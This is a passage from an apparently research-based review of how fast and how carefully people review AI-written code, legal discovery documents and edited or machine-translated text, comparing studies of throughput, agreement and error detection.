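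Reviewers came under similar pressure at Meta, a much larger company. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* reports that significant lines per change landed by a person rose by 106 per cent in a year, and changes per developer rose by 51 per cent. Multiplying the two suggests that each developer produced about three times as many lines, though combining averages this way gives only a rough estimate. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting for review.

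### Harms that reverts and quick fixes miss

He and colleagues found no sign, in the two measures they had, that more defects were reaching users. One would expect more if people read less of the code, unless tests and AI reviewers catch them. Reverts, which are pull requests that undo an earlier change, made up a slightly smaller share of all pull requests than before. In the two weeks after an AI-written change was merged, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than to open a new feature there.

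A revert requires someone to notice a fault, trace it to a particular change and decide that undoing the change is easier than patching it. An undiscovered security hole leads to no revert. If fewer people read the code, they may also notice fewer faults, which would keep the revert rate low even if the code were faulty.

The measure of quick fixes counts only fixes that the original author makes in the first two weeks. It misses faults that a colleague repairs or that customers report a month later. The researchers also had no record of which files each fix touched, so they couldn't tell whether it repaired the recent change or something older.

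Reverts per developer rose by a factor of 1.4 while pull requests per developer rose by a factor of 1.8, so reverts fell relative to pull requests. But customers are affected by the number of faults, whatever share of the changes they make up. Bug fixes per developer rose by a factor of 2.6, faster than pull requests as a whole. The company's data don't show whether this happened because AI made it easier to clear a backlog of old bugs or because the new code contained more bugs.

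Neither measure would detect code that works but is hard to maintain, such as a second copy of an existing function. Nor would either detect a loss of understanding among the staff. One developer whom Newman and colleagues interviewed called code review the main way of keeping up with what was happening in the product. A team that stops reading code might not notice this loss until it has to make a difficult change. Accordingly, He and colleagues claim only to have evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

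Meta reports that the changes its automated system handled had a third of the revert rate and a fiftieth of the production incident rate of other changes. However, the system is designed to select safe changes. For code written by people, for instance, the default setting admits only the 5 per cent that a statistical model scores as least risky. The ratios show that the system can pick out safe changes, but they do not measure how many more faults a human reviewer would have found in them.

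### What reviewers say about their time

Researchers have had to ask reviewers how many hours they spend reviewing. Newman and colleagues interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company, most of them chosen for their heavy reviewing loads, and then surveyed a random sample of the company's developers in July and August 2026. The median respondent reported reviewing for 6 to 10 hours a week. At 200 lines an hour, a reviewer could read 1,200 to 2,000 lines in that time if they spent all of it reading.

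The researchers emailed 28,130 people and used 2,590 responses, about 9 per cent. People who find reviewing a burden had more reason to answer, which would inflate both the reported hours and the complaints, but the most overloaded reviewers may not have had time. The researchers sampled people who had posted a comment on the company's development platform in the previous six weeks, so the survey probably underrepresents those who mostly approve without commenting.

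Among respondents who could compare their work with the time before AI, 71 per cent said their reviewing had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent, and 14 per cent disagreed. Fifty-six per cent said they now spend more effort checking that a change addresses the right problem.

The interviews suggest two reasons for this shift. Some developers said that AI tools clear up the small errors, which frees people to think about the design. If the tools do this reliably, a reviewer can skip many lines and miss little. Others had too much to read and had to choose what to focus on, so small errors may get through. The tools don't seem reliable enough to rule this out, since 54 per cent of those who answered the question said that AI comments missed important issues at least half the time.

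When asked how often they fell short of the review they had wanted to do, 47 per cent of respondents said more often than before AI and 19 per cent said less often. Forty-two per cent felt more pressure to review quickly and 13 per cent felt less. One interviewee said of code authors that "they want an approval, they don't want a review."

Newman and colleagues tested four measures of how much respondents used AI for review or saw its comments, and none was associated with less difficulty keeping up. People who used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty than people who didn't. The most likely explanation is that people with the longest review queues were the first to seek help, and several interviewees described doing so. Yet 68 per cent of respondents said AI had made their reviewing faster, and 78 per cent said it had made their reviewing better.

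These answers are compatible if each review takes less time but there are more reviews to do. Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026), in *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, found something like this in open-source projects. They compared 689 project maintainers who began using GitHub's AI reviewer with maintainers who had not yet started. After adopting it, maintainers reviewed about 10 per cent more pull requests, with about 14 per cent more comments on each.

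Xu and colleagues suggest that contributors submit more when they expect instant feedback. Submissions from people jumped in the first month and later fell below those in the comparison group, while submissions from automated accounts kept rising. Most of these accounts ran simple rule-based programs for jobs such as updating dependencies, so the result is weak evidence about code written by AI agents. Maintainers may also have turned on the AI reviewer because they expected a busy period, in which case submissions would have risen without it.

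### How reviewers divide their effort

A reviewer can spend as many hours on AI-written code as on human-written code but divide them differently. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 practitioners in 31 countries to rank eight reviewing activities from 1 (most time) to 8 (least time), once for human-written pull requests and once for AI-written ones.

Running the code rose most in rank, from an average of 5.98 for human-written changes to 4.91 for AI-written ones. Checking the tests and inspecting the surrounding code each rose by about half a place. Working out the author's intent from the description fell from 2.98 to 4.01, and writing feedback also fell. Reasoning about difficult logic ranked near the top for both. These ranks don't measure whether an AI-written change takes more hours in total.

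Design and maintainability ranked about half a place lower for AI-written changes, whereas Newman and colleagues found a shift towards design at the company they studied. Both findings could be true, because the surveys asked different questions. Newman and colleagues asked how reviewing in general had changed over time, while Rahman and colleagues asked about two kinds of pull request that the same person reviews today. A developer could think about design more than in 2023 and still first run an AI-written change to see whether it works. The low rank for reading descriptions may also mean that reviewers distrust what an AI wrote about its own code and look for the intent elsewhere.

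Respondents said they were stricter with AI-written code than with human-written code. If they were short of time and still unsure about part of a change, 44 per cent said they would block an AI-written pull request until the doubt was resolved, compared with 19 per cent for a human-written one. They were also less willing to accept good tests as sufficient evidence for AI-written changes, and more often wanted to reason through the critical cases themselves.

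This would be slow work, and it is hard to reconcile with practice at a company where reviewers approve about half of all pull requests without comment. Respondents may have described the review they think they should do. The survey also asked about one pull request at a time, with no others waiting. And the practitioners who answered may be more careful than most.

### AI-written changes in open-source projects

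Several research groups have studied AIDev, a public collection of pull requests by AI agents. Duma and colleagues examined 33,596 of them, all from projects with at least 100 stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks. The projects' histories contained no review comments on 61 per cent of these pull requests. Other AI agents were the only reviewers of another 23 per cent, and people took part in reviewing the remaining 16 per cent.

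Duma and colleagues counted a pull request without comments as unreviewed because they could not detect silent reading, so people may have looked at more than 16 per cent of the changes. Their figure is therefore more comparable to the 21 per cent of pull requests with a commented review in the study by He and colleagues than to the 68 per cent with any human review.

Human participation in review was about as low for human-written code. In projects that had both kinds of pull request, people took part in reviewing 30 per cent of the AI-written ones and 31 per cent of the human-written ones. However, about a quarter of human comments on AI-written changes were instructions to an AI tool, such as a request to fix a failed check, compared with under 2 per cent on human-written changes. The remaining comments include thanks and one-word approvals as well as criticism of the code, so people may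 evaluate AI-written changes less, even though they take part in reviewing both kinds at similar rates.

Some changes merged into the main program too quickly for anyone to have read them after submission. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (Dao, Pham and colleagues, 2026) found that 28 per cent of 33,707 agent-written pull requests merged within a minute. The median one changed 68 lines, which would take about 20 minutes to read at 200 lines an hour.

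Nearly all of these instant merges came from OpenAI's Codex. It wrote about 65 per cent of the pull requests in the sample, and 43 per cent of its work merged within a minute, compared with 3 per cent or less for the other agents listed. Such a large difference probably reflects how people used Codex more than how careful they were. A developer working alone might ask Codex for a change, read the result in Codex's own window, and only then create the pull request and merge it immediately. GitHub would have no record of that reading. It is not known how many people did this or how closely they read.

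Dao and colleagues also tried to predict which agent-written changes would take reviewers the most effort. Most of the predictive power came from the size and spread of the change, and very little from its description. They measured effort by counting reviews and comments, including those from bots, so their results can't be converted into hours either.

The AIDev collection also provides the best evidence on what happens as reviewers get used to AI-written code. *Habituation at the Gate*, the first section's study of 400 repeat reviewers, split each person's reviews into an earlier and a later period. The share of reviews that ended in approval rose from 30 to 37 per cent, and the share that requested changes fell from 11 to 6 per cent. The pull requests had not become smaller. In the same projects, approval of human-written changes fell while approval of AI-written changes rose, so reviewers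 had not just become more lenient in general.

The researchers think habit is the most likely explanation, partly because the reviewers whose approvals rose most also cut their comments most. But more approvals would lead to fewer comments even if everyone read as closely as before, because reviewers have to explain the changes they want but can approve without writing anything. The agents also received updates during the seven-month study, and if their code improved, approving more of it was reasonable. To tell habit from justified trust, researchers would need to count the defects in the changes approved early and late in the study.

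### Reading faster or reading less

At the company that He and colleagues studied, throughput rose mainly because people read a smaller share of the code. By April 2026, almost a third of pull requests had no human reviewer. The median reviewer continued to comment on about three changes a month, a number that would probably have risen if reviewers had learned to read faster with the same care.

Silent approvals are harder to interpret. They can follow a careful reading, and they accounted for half of the company's pull requests before AI wrote much of the code. Since then, each reviewer has given more of them, and the changes have become longer. Suppose a reviewer used to approve ten 35-line changes a month, reading 200 lines an hour, which took an hour and three-quarters. Twenty 61-line changes total 1,220 lines and would take about six hours at the same pace. To finish in the original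 time, the reviewer would have to read about 700 lines an hour, well above the speeds that Smart Bear recommended after its study at Cisco.

Reviewers might have found the extra four hours for reading code in the time AI saved them on writing it. They also worked a little more, with the average developer active on about one more day a month and the share of activity outside normal hours rising from 7 to 11 per cent. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 34 per cent of respondents to one question said they had set aside more time for review because of the growing volume. Some of the additional silent approvals may well have followed a proper reading, but the survey answers about pressure and thoroughness make it unlikely that all of them did.

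Reading less can be a sensible choice. A developer who skips a spelling correction to study a change to the payment system has probably used the hour well, and Meta's system applies the same idea on a large scale. But dividing the lines a company merges by the hours its reviewers work would then overstate the review rate, because no human read many of those lines.

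## Lawyers' speed and consistency in document review

In American lawsuits, each side must hand over relevant documents when the other side asks for them, a process called discovery. Government agencies make similar demands in investigations. A large company may hold millions of emails and files, so it pays lawyers to open them one at a time and decide which to hand over. Managers count how many documents each lawyer finishes, so the trade has many figures for documents reviewed per hour.

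Document review is the main expense of handing over electronic documents. *Where the Money Goes* (2012), a study by the American research institute RAND, covers 57 cases at eight very large companies. Review typically accounted for about 73 per cent of the cost, processing the files for 19 per cent and collecting them for 8 per cent. The companies were not a representative sample, so the shares may differ elsewhere.

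### What the reviewer decides

A responsiveness review starts from a written request, such as one for all documents about shredding records. The reviewer reads each document on screen and marks it responsive or non-responsive. Reviewers often also have to decide which issues in the case the document concerns, whether it is important enough to flag, and whether it is privileged. A party can withhold privileged documents, such as confidential legal advice to a client.

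Barnett and Godjevac describe one such review in a paper for the DESI IV Workshop on Setting Standards for Searching Electronically Stored Information In Discovery Proceedings (2011). The lawyers had about three hours of training on the case and an hour on the software. They reviewed documents in batches of about 100 and had to finish each batch before requesting the next. They made one decision for each "family" (an email and its attachments), so a single responsive attachment made the whole family responsive.

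The training is an example of the context time F in the first section's formula. Each team had 6 to 17 lawyers, so four hours of training each came to 24 to 68 hours per team. Reading the 28,000 documents at 50 an hour would take about 560 hours, so training added roughly 4 to 12 per cent to the reading time.

Many projects also have a second level of review, in which another lawyer checks some of the first reviewer's decisions. Documents marked responsive are usually checked again because they are about to go to the other side and may contain privileged material. Barnett and Godjevac point out that documents wrongly marked non-responsive usually stay undiscovered unless someone re-reads or samples the documents marked non-responsive. The second reviewer may therefore overturn few decisions even when the first missed many responsive documents.

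### Documents per hour

Managers commonly plan for 50 to 60 documents an hour. Cole, in a case report for the law firm Foley & Lardner, calls this the "hoped-for industry standard" and describes a project on which contract lawyers reviewed fewer than 30 an hour. Colaizzo (2019), in *DISCO Review is 60% Faster than Industry Average*, writes that most review firms budget for 60, and that a client scoffed at the number. Colaizzo's company, DISCO, sells review software and services, and another of its marketing documents, *How Case Teams Can Meet Tight Deadlines*, assumes 40 an hour for contract lawyers and 50 for in-house lawyers. DISCO uses these figures to show that its service is faster, so it benefits if they are low.

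ABA Journal's *Lawyer's Lament* reports a complaint from a contract lawyer, paid about $23 an hour, whose team received an email telling them to review about 80 documents an hour. According to the email, everyone on the team was reviewing less than half that many.

Researchers have measured slower rates. *Document Categorization in Legal Electronic Discovery* (Roitblat, Kershaw and Oot, 2009) reports that volunteers in a 2008 search experiment, mostly law students, averaged 21.5 documents an hour. For *Accuracy, Agreement, Speed, and Perceived Difficulty of Users' Relevance Judgments for E-Discovery* (Wang, 2011), software timed four law students and four library science students as they each judged 400 documents. The students averaged 28.5 documents an hour, and individual averages on a single topic ranged from 13 to 83. Wang's documents were probably harder than usual, because a senior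 lawyer had overruled an earlier reviewer on many of them.

RAND gives 100 documents an hour as the most ambitious claim for unaided review, which allows 36 seconds per document. In that time, a trained speed reader could skim about 600 words and understand half of them, but would have no time left to make a decision. Vendors of software that groups similar documents claim 200 to 500 an hour. RAND thought reviewers could reach such rates only by applying one decision to dozens or hundreds of documents at once, which would leave most of them unread.

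| Source | Documents per hour | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Roitblat and colleagues | 21.5 | Average of volunteers in an experiment |
| Wang | 28.5 | Average of eight students, timed by software |
| Cole | Under 30, later over 60 | One project, before and after reordering |
| ABA Journal | Under 40 | A manager's email demanding 80 |
| DISCO | 40 to 50 | Vendor's assumption about other reviewers |
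| Colaizzo | 60 | Vendor's account of what firms budget |
| RAND | 100 | Most ambitious claim for unaided review |

### What changes the pace

A document can be a one-line email or a long contract, and length explains much of the variation in review speed. On Cole's project, large differences in speed between reviewers almost disappeared once the project manager accounted for the type and size of their documents. Wang found that a few documents took much of the time. On the topic that most students found hardest, all eight students judged more than 60 of the 100 documents in three minutes or less each, while a few documents, most of them long, took more than ten minutes.

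The order of the documents can also affect review speed. Cole's reviewers began with batches in date order. The project manager then gave half the reviewers batches that kept email conversations together and grouped them by subject. After two days these reviewers were doing more than 60 documents an hour, while the others stayed at around 30. Second-level reviewers did not overturn more decisions than before. This was a short trial on one project, and Cole doesn't explain how the manager chose who would switch. The team had earlier tried highlighting key terms, which made no measurable difference.

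The reviewers told the project manager that they could now think about one topic at a time and no longer had to keep checking the coding manual. So some of the time they saved had before been spent answering the questions rather than reading. Reviewers presumably slow down further when they have more questions to answer or must decide whether a document is privileged, which may require finding out who wrote to whom and why. Neither Cole nor Wang measured how much time each question adds.

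Wang found no sign that the students judged responsive documents faster, even though a reviewer can stop at the first relevant passage. The students judged about four more non-responsive documents an hour than responsive ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

Wang also found no consistent link between speed and accuracy. Faster students were less accurate on one topic (a correlation of −0.50), more accurate on another (0.80), and neither on the remaining two. With only eight people per topic, these correlations are unreliable. Students took longer and made more mistakes on documents they rated as difficult, so difficulty can hide the effect of speed, as it can in code inspection.

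### The Verizon documents, reviewed again

Roitblat and colleagues studied a much larger review, which the telephone company Verizon carried out for the US Justice Department when buying its competitor MCI. In about four months, 225 lawyers reviewed 1,600,047 documents at a cost of $13.6 million, or $8.50 each. One team judged relevance and another judged privilege.

The review ran 16 hours a day, seven days a week, so the 225 lawyers probably worked in shifts. At eight hours a day each for 120 days, they would have spent 216,000 hours and reviewed 7.4 documents an hour, at a believable cost of $63 an hour. Even if half of them were absent on any given day, the rate would be only about 15 documents an hour. If they had all worked the full 16 hours, the total would be 432,000 hours and the rate about 3.7. These are rough estimates, but the project seems to have taken several times as many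 hours as expected from the planning norm. Privilege review, training and checking probably account for some of the difference.

About two years later, two teams of five experienced reviewers each judged a random sample of 5,000 of these documents without seeing the original decisions. Team A agreed with the original review on 76 per cent of the documents and Team B on 72 per cent. The two teams agreed with each other on 70 per cent. Two commercial software systems, which classified the whole collection, agreed with the original review on 83 and 84 per cent. One system had learned partly from the two teams' decisions.

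These percentages overstate how consistent all the reviewers were. The original lawyers had marked about 90 per cent of the sample non-responsive, so a person who marked every document non-responsive without opening it would have agreed with them about 90 per cent of the time, more often than either team or either system did.

Agreement on the responsive documents is more informative than overall agreement. Of the 488 documents that the original lawyers had marked responsive, Team A marked 49 per cent responsive and Team B 54 per cent. The software's figures on the full collection were similar, at 46 and 53 per cent. The software agreed with the original lawyers more often overall because it marked fewer of the other documents responsive. The study shows that the software could match human reviewers, but not that either found the right documents.

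### Seven teams and one set of documents

Barnett and Godjevac used data from a company choosing a review provider. Five providers and two law firms coded the same documents, which formed 12,130 families after the researchers removed those with technical or coding errors. All seven teams agreed on 43 per cent of the families, marking 9 per cent responsive and 34 per cent non-responsive. If each team had guessed at random while keeping its own share of responsive families, all seven would have agreed on about 3 per cent.

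Pairs of teams agreed on 75 per cent of document families on average, ranging from 66 to 85 per cent. The share marked responsive varied from 23 to 54 per cent between teams. The company had hoped to use a law firm's decisions as the correct answers, but it didn't trust either firm's decisions enough, and it never determined which team was best.

Barnett and Godjevac, who worked for the discovery services vendor Iron Mountain, argued that relevance is a matter of degree and that each team set a different threshold. They recommended using software to review the clear-cut documents.

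Their data support this for the two teams that disagreed most. The strictest team marked 2,799 families responsive, and the most inclusive team marked 93 per cent of those responsive, along with nearly 4,000 others. They disagreed mostly about how broadly to read the request. But the two teams that re-read Verizon's documents marked similar shares responsive (24 and 29 per cent) and mostly chose different documents, which a difference in strictness can't explain.

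### Manual and technology-assisted review

Researchers need a reference answer to find out which reviewers are right. Grossman and Cormack (2011), in *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient*, used one from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of search experiments run by the US standards agency. The 2009 experiment used 836,165 emails and attachments from the energy company Enron and mock document requests written by lawyers.

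Grossman and Cormack compared manual and technology-assisted review on five requests. In the manual reviews, law students or professional reviewers read a sample of about 7,000 documents per request, and the researchers used the sample to estimate how the reviewers would have done on the whole collection. In technology-assisted review, people judge some documents and software uses those judgements to find or rank others. A team from the University of Waterloo used this method for four requests, and the company H5 used it for the fifth.

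The manual reviews found an average of 59 per cent of the responsive documents (their recall, or detection yield), compared with 77 per cent for the assisted reviews, though this difference could be due to chance. Precision, the share of documents marked responsive that really are, differed much more, at 32 per cent for manual review and 85 per cent for assisted review.

Precision can be low even when reviewers have a low false-alarm rate. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 documents are responsive. A reviewer who finds 600 of them and wrongly marks 2 per cent of the other 99,000 will hand over 1,980 irrelevant documents, so precision is 23 per cent.

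The Waterloo team spent 118 hours on its four requests, about 30 hours each. It first searched for and judged about 12,500 documents at 22 seconds each, then judged about 50,000 that its software had ranked, at 3 seconds each, or 1,200 an hour. Reading the entire collection at 50 documents an hour would take about 16,700 hours per request. The team saved most of that time by leaving documents unread, and read fewer than 2 per cent of them for the average request. The 3-second pace would be a poor guide to reading unfamiliar documents, because the team judged the ranked documents with a single keystroke.

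Grossman and Cormack picked these two teams out of eleven because they expected those teams to do best, so the comparison shows what assisted review can achieve rather than its typical results. Both also had roles in the experiment. Cormack took part in Waterloo's work, and Grossman was the senior lawyer who settled disputes about the request H5 handled.

### How the reference answer was set

At TREC, a first reviewer's decision counted as correct unless a competing team appealed, in which case a senior lawyer decided. Teams had no reason to appeal when they agreed with a mistake, so errors they shared with the first reviewer stayed in the reference answer and made both look more accurate. The teams could also ask the senior lawyer what counted as relevant. Manual reviewers had the lawyer's written guidelines, which Grossman and Cormack say were more detailed than what the teams received.

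The choice of reference answer can change the results more than the choice of reviewer. The two later teams had recall of about 50 per cent when measured against Verizon's original review. Recall rose to 77 and 84 per cent when Grossman and Cormack recalculated it using the later teams' own decisions, with a senior Verizon lawyer settling their disagreements. That lawyer, Oot, was also one of the study's authors. The second standard favours the teams because it treats them as correct whenever they agree.

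### Mistakes or ambiguous instructions

Grossman and Cormack examined 211 responsive documents that professional reviewers had missed on two requests. They judged 65 per cent of the misses to be plain errors, such as rejecting an email about fantasy football dues for a request about fantasy football. They considered 4 per cent debatable. In the other 31 per cent, the reviewer's decision conflicted with the senior lawyer's interpretation but was defensible under another reasonable one. One of these documents was an automatic warning that a mailbox was nearly full, which the senior lawyer counted as relevant to the destruction of documents.

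In a second paper, for the DESI IV Workshop, Grossman and Cormack extended the analysis to all seven requests. Senior lawyers had overturned 89 per cent of the roughly 3,000 decisions that teams appealed. Grossman and Cormack re-read a sample of these decisions and thought the senior lawyer was clearly right in nearly nine cases out of ten. They had expected mostly ambiguous documents, which makes the result more convincing. However, teams appealed only about 6 per cent of all decisions, presumably those where they thought they could win.

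The senior lawyers could change their minds too. Grossman re-read ten documents on which Cormack had questioned Grossman's earlier rulings, without being reminded of those rulings. Of the five originally ruled responsive, Grossman now judged three non-responsive and one arguable.

e-Discovery Team's *Analysis of the Official Report on the 2011 TREC Legal Track* (2012) calls this uncertainty about the standard the "fuzzy lens problem". It notes that other researchers disagree with Grossman and Cormack and think judgements of relevance are inherently fuzzy. Webber, Toth and Desamito (2012), in *Effect of written instructions on assessor agreement*, tested whether better instructions help. Two people judged TREC documents, some from a general description of the topic and others from detailed guidelines. The detailed guidelines did not significantly increase agreement, either between the two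 people or with the official answers.

This is evidence against vague instructions being the main cause of disagreement, though a study of two people could easily miss a moderate effect. It doesn't settle whether the remaining disagreement comes from carelessness or from documents that have no clear answer. RAND attributed disagreement among reviewers to human error, but Barnett and Godjevac's data include both strict and inclusive teams, which suggests that interpretation matters too.

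### What another hour of review buys

If a team reviews 50 documents an hour and a second team agrees with it on 75 per cent of them, the second team would decide 12 or 13 of each hour's documents differently. A second reading should catch some of the errors if the cause is inattention, but if the two teams interpret the request differently, more reading won't help and a senior lawyer has to decide what the request covers.

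At 50 documents an hour, one team would need 100 hours to read the 5,000 documents in the Verizon sample, and a second team would need another 100. The two teams disagreed on 1,487 documents, which a third lawyer would need about 30 hours to settle at the same pace. The total is about 230 hours, or 22 documents per reviewer-hour. The extra work raised agreement with the original review to 80 per cent, from 76 and 72 per cent for the separate teams. Because the original review was itself unreliable, even this small gain may not mean that the final decisions were more accurate.

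### Prices and practice in 2026

Clients still pay for human review by the hour or by the document. ComplexDiscovery's *The Pricing Pulse* (2026) reports a survey of 53 people in the industry, nearly all in the United States. For remote review, the most common answers among those who gave a price were $25 to $40 an hour and $0.50 to $1.00 per document. Dividing the hourly rates by the per-document prices gives 25 to 80 documents an hour, a range that includes both the planning norm and the slower pace that Cole first encountered. This is a loose check, because different people may have answered the two questions and 30 per cent did not know the price per document.

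Generative AI has no standard price yet. In another instalment of *The Pricing Pulse* (2026), per-document and hybrid pricing tied as the most common models. Hybrid pricing can combine document fees with a subscription. The law firm Finnegan reports that Relativity, a maker of review software, began including unlimited AI-assisted review in its standard service in October 2025, and that its competitor Everlaw announced a similar plan weeks later. This makes the software's first pass cheaper, but lawyers still need time to check its decisions.

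The speeds vendors report for AI-assisted review can also include documents that no lawyer read. DISCO reports an "effective" speed of 121 documents an hour on a project where its AI had identified 86 per cent of the responsive documents after reviewers had read 44 per cent of the collection. If the 121 counts the whole collection, the reviewers read about 53 documents an hour, which is within the old planning norm.

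## Pages per hour in copyediting, proofreading and translation revision

Editors quote their pace in manuscript pages of 250 words, which makes their rates easier to compare than those of lawyers, whose documents can be from one line to a hundred pages long. Most of the editors' rates come from handbooks and price surveys, which editors use to estimate how long a job will take. Researchers have timed translators more closely, often with software that records every keystroke as they correct machine translations.

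### What each kind of editing looks for

A manuscript can go through several kinds of editing before publication. *What editors charge*, a guide from the association Editors Canada, separates them by what the editor looks for. Structural editors deal with content and organisation, and stylistic editors rewrite unclear or clumsy sentences. Copyeditors correct grammar, spelling and punctuation, and check that the manuscript is consistent. Proofreaders come last and look for small errors in the designed pages.

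None of this work establishes that a text is true. If a company history gives the founding year as 1984 in one chapter and 1987 in another, a copyeditor should notice and ask the author which is right. But if both chapters give the same wrong year, the copyeditor has no reason to question it. Finding that error takes fact-checking, which Editors Canada lists as a separate service.

Copyeditors catch some factual errors. Belcher, in *How to Hire & Work With an Academic Copyeditor*, expects them to correct wrong dates and totals that don't add up, and to compare citations with the reference list. These checks find errors that are visible within the manuscript or that the editor already knows about, but they won't reliably find a false claim that is plausible and consistent with the rest of the manuscript.

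Pages-per-hour rates for editing also don't show what share of errors editors catch. According to EditFast's *What editing costs, and how it is priced*, no professional body publishes a limit on how many errors may remain after an edit. EditFast, which sells editing, tells clients that they are paying for a described piece of work, not a result.

### Rates in the handbooks

Editors Canada reproduces a planning guide from the 2019 edition of *The Copyeditor's Handbook*, by Einsohn and Schwartz. The table gives the guide's rates in pages per hour, with words per hour in brackets.

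| Work | Standard text | Difficult text |
|---|---|---|
| Structural or stylistic editing | 2 to 3 (500 to 750) | 1 to 2 (250 to 500) |
| Copyediting | 4 to 7 (1,000 to 1,750) | 2 to 4 (500 to 1,000) |
| Proofreading | 6 to 9 (1,500 to 2,250) | 4 to 6 (1,000 to 1,500) |

Difficult text takes roughly twice as long to copyedit as standard text. Editors Canada says that highly specialised terminology and authors writing in a second language can slow the work. The condition of the text can matter more than the type of editing, since proofreading a difficult text is about as slow as copyediting a standard one.

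Other handbooks give similar figures. In *How fast can you edit?*, Enslen compared seven sources for ACES, a society of editors. The lowest range was 4 to 5 pages an hour, from *The Chicago Manual of Style*, and the highest was 5 to 10, from the Editorial Freelancers Association. The rest fell between 4 and 8, and Enslen settled on about 6. These rates are for double-spaced pages, so 6 pages an hour is only about 3 single-spaced pages.

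This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Enslen doesn't mention timed work behind any of the seven figures and handbook writers may well have taken their numbers from one another. Editors who bill by the hour or have to defend their speed also have some reason to prefer a slow standard.

Academic copyediting is slower. Belcher gives an average of 4 pages an hour and a usual range of 2 to 5, with half a page an hour for the worst manuscripts and 8 pages for very clean ones. Setting up a manuscript takes another two or three hours, which is part of the context time F in the first section's formula. If the average excludes set-up, a 30-page article takes 7.5 hours of editing and about 10 hours in all, or 3 pages an hour. A 500-page book takes 125 hours of editing, and set-up adds only about 2 per cent. Belcher also says that editors speed up during a book as they learn which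 mistakes the author makes.

Editors Canada says an experienced freelancer typically bills 20 to 25 hours a week. Copyediting a 75,000-word book (300 manuscript pages) at 4 to 7 pages an hour takes 43 to 75 hours, or about two to four weeks for a freelancer with no other jobs.

### Inferring pace from prices

Many editors quote both an hourly price and a per-word price. Dividing the hourly price by the per-word price gives an implied pace, as it did for document review. An editor who charges $50 an hour or 2.5 cents a word would earn the same either way at 2,000 words, or 8 pages, an hour.

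The Editorial Freelancers Association's *About these rates* (2026) lists hourly and per-word rates for many kinds of work, based on a survey of more than 1,100 people about their 2025 rates. The association notes in its announcement of the results (Editorial Freelancers Association, 2026) that non-members took part for the first time and that the figures are only for guidance. Dividing the midpoint of each hourly range by the midpoint of the per-word range gives the words per hour in the table. The last column shows the association's listed pace from the same chart.

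| Work | Price per hour | Price per word | Implied pages an hour | Listed pages an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copyediting fiction | $40 to $50 | 2.0 to 2.7¢ | 7.7 | 6 to 10 |
| Copyediting nonfiction | $45 to $60 | 3.0 to 4.0¢ | 6.0 | 5 to 9 |
| Copyediting humanities scholarship | $50 to $60 | 4.0 to 5.0¢ | 4.9 | 5 to 9.5 |
| Copyediting legal text | $50 to $62.50 | 3.0 to 4.5¢ | 6.0 | 8 to 10.5 |
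| Proofreading fiction | $35 to $45 | 1.2 to 2.0¢ | 10.0 | 10 to 15 |
| Proofreading nonfiction | $40 to $55 | 2.0 to 3.0¢ | 7.6 | 7 to 12 |
| Proofreading humanities scholarship | $41 to $50 | 2.8 to 4.0¢ | 5.4 | 8 to 12 |

The implied copyediting rates are close to the handbooks' range for standard text. But the implied pace is below the middle of the listed range in every row, and below the whole range for legal and scholarly work. Editors may quote their speed on text that needs little work, but set a price per word that also covers set-up, correspondence and the occasional bad manuscript.

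The estimate also depends on the method. EditFast divided the ends of the fiction rate ranges instead of the midpoints and got 1,500 to 2,500 words an hour, or 6 to 10 pages. That range pairs the lowest hourly rate with the highest per-word rate, and the highest hourly rate with the lowest per-word rate, although perhaps no single editor charges either combination.

Prices are weaker evidence of pace than timed work. As with the prices for document review, different people may have given the two figures, and what clients are willing to pay affects both. The listed pace is also imperfect evidence. The Editorial Freelancers Association's *2023 Rates Survey* says that members stated their own pace in a survey of their 2019 work, and the newer figures may come from a similar question. The association's instructions, *Completing the 2025 EFA Rate Survey* (2025), warn that the form accepts entries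 in any format, which makes mistakes easier.

### How much slower editing is than reading

Brysbaert's *How many words do we read per minute?* (2019) combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants. It found that adults silently read English nonfiction at an average of 238 words a minute and fiction at 260. The nonfiction speed comes to 14,280 words, or 57 manuscript pages, an hour.

Copyediting standard text at 4 to 7 pages an hour therefore takes 8 to 14 times as long as reading it, and proofreading at 6 to 9 pages an hour takes about 6 to 10 times as long. At six pages an hour, a copyeditor spends ten minutes on a page that takes just over a minute to read. Some editors may read everything twice, depending on their agreement with the client, but two ordinary readings would take only about two of those ten minutes. Editors presumably spend the rest deciding what to change, making the changes,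 looking things up and writing questions to the author.

Someone who claims to have copyedited 50 pages in an hour may have read them all, but has not done copyediting as the handbooks define it.

### Timing editors on single sentences

Vadehra, Saunders and colleagues (2025), in *Time Is Effort*, timed eight professional editors at the editing company Scribendi as they corrected 5,789 English sentences from two standard tests of grammar software. Each sentence came in three versions, the original and the outputs of two grammar programs. A different editor corrected each version, making as few changes as possible, and survey software recorded the time.

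The original sentences took 1.91 seconds a word, which is about 1,885 words or 7.5 pages an hour. This is slightly faster than Einsohn and Schwartz's range for copyediting standard text and in the middle of their range for proofreading. That seems about right for editors who corrected grammar but didn't have to check consistency or query an author. The measured speed gives some support to the handbook rates.

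The true average may be slower, because Vadehra and colleagues discarded the corrections that took longer than 250 seconds, about 2 per cent of the total. Some of those delays were probably breaks, but hard sentences may have caused others.

Editors needed 1.57 seconds a word after one grammar program and 1.67 after the other, a saving of only 13 to 18 per cent. They still had to compare the program's version with the original and decide whether anything was wrong. Reading both versions at Brysbaert's speed would take about half a second a word, so most of the editors' time went on something other than plain reading. Both programs are several years old, and a current language model might save more.

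Rewording and punctuation changes added the most time, and whether a sentence needed any correction also made a difference. The researchers' best model, which used sentence length and the number and type of edits, had a correlation of only 0.57 with the actual times, explaining about a third of the variation. Counting the changes in an edited document is therefore a poor way to estimate how long the editing took.

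### Post-editing machine translation

Two studies of language models found that post-editing a machine translation is faster than translating from scratch. Castaldo, Castilho and colleagues (2025), in *Extending CREAMT*, found a significant time saving for professional literary translators. *Machine translation for language access in government settings* reports the same for legal documents translated from English to Spanish, in a keystroke-logging study of 27 professionals. The post-edited translations were about as good as those the professionals wrote from scratch, and GPT-4's drafts scored higher than those of DeepL and Google Translate.

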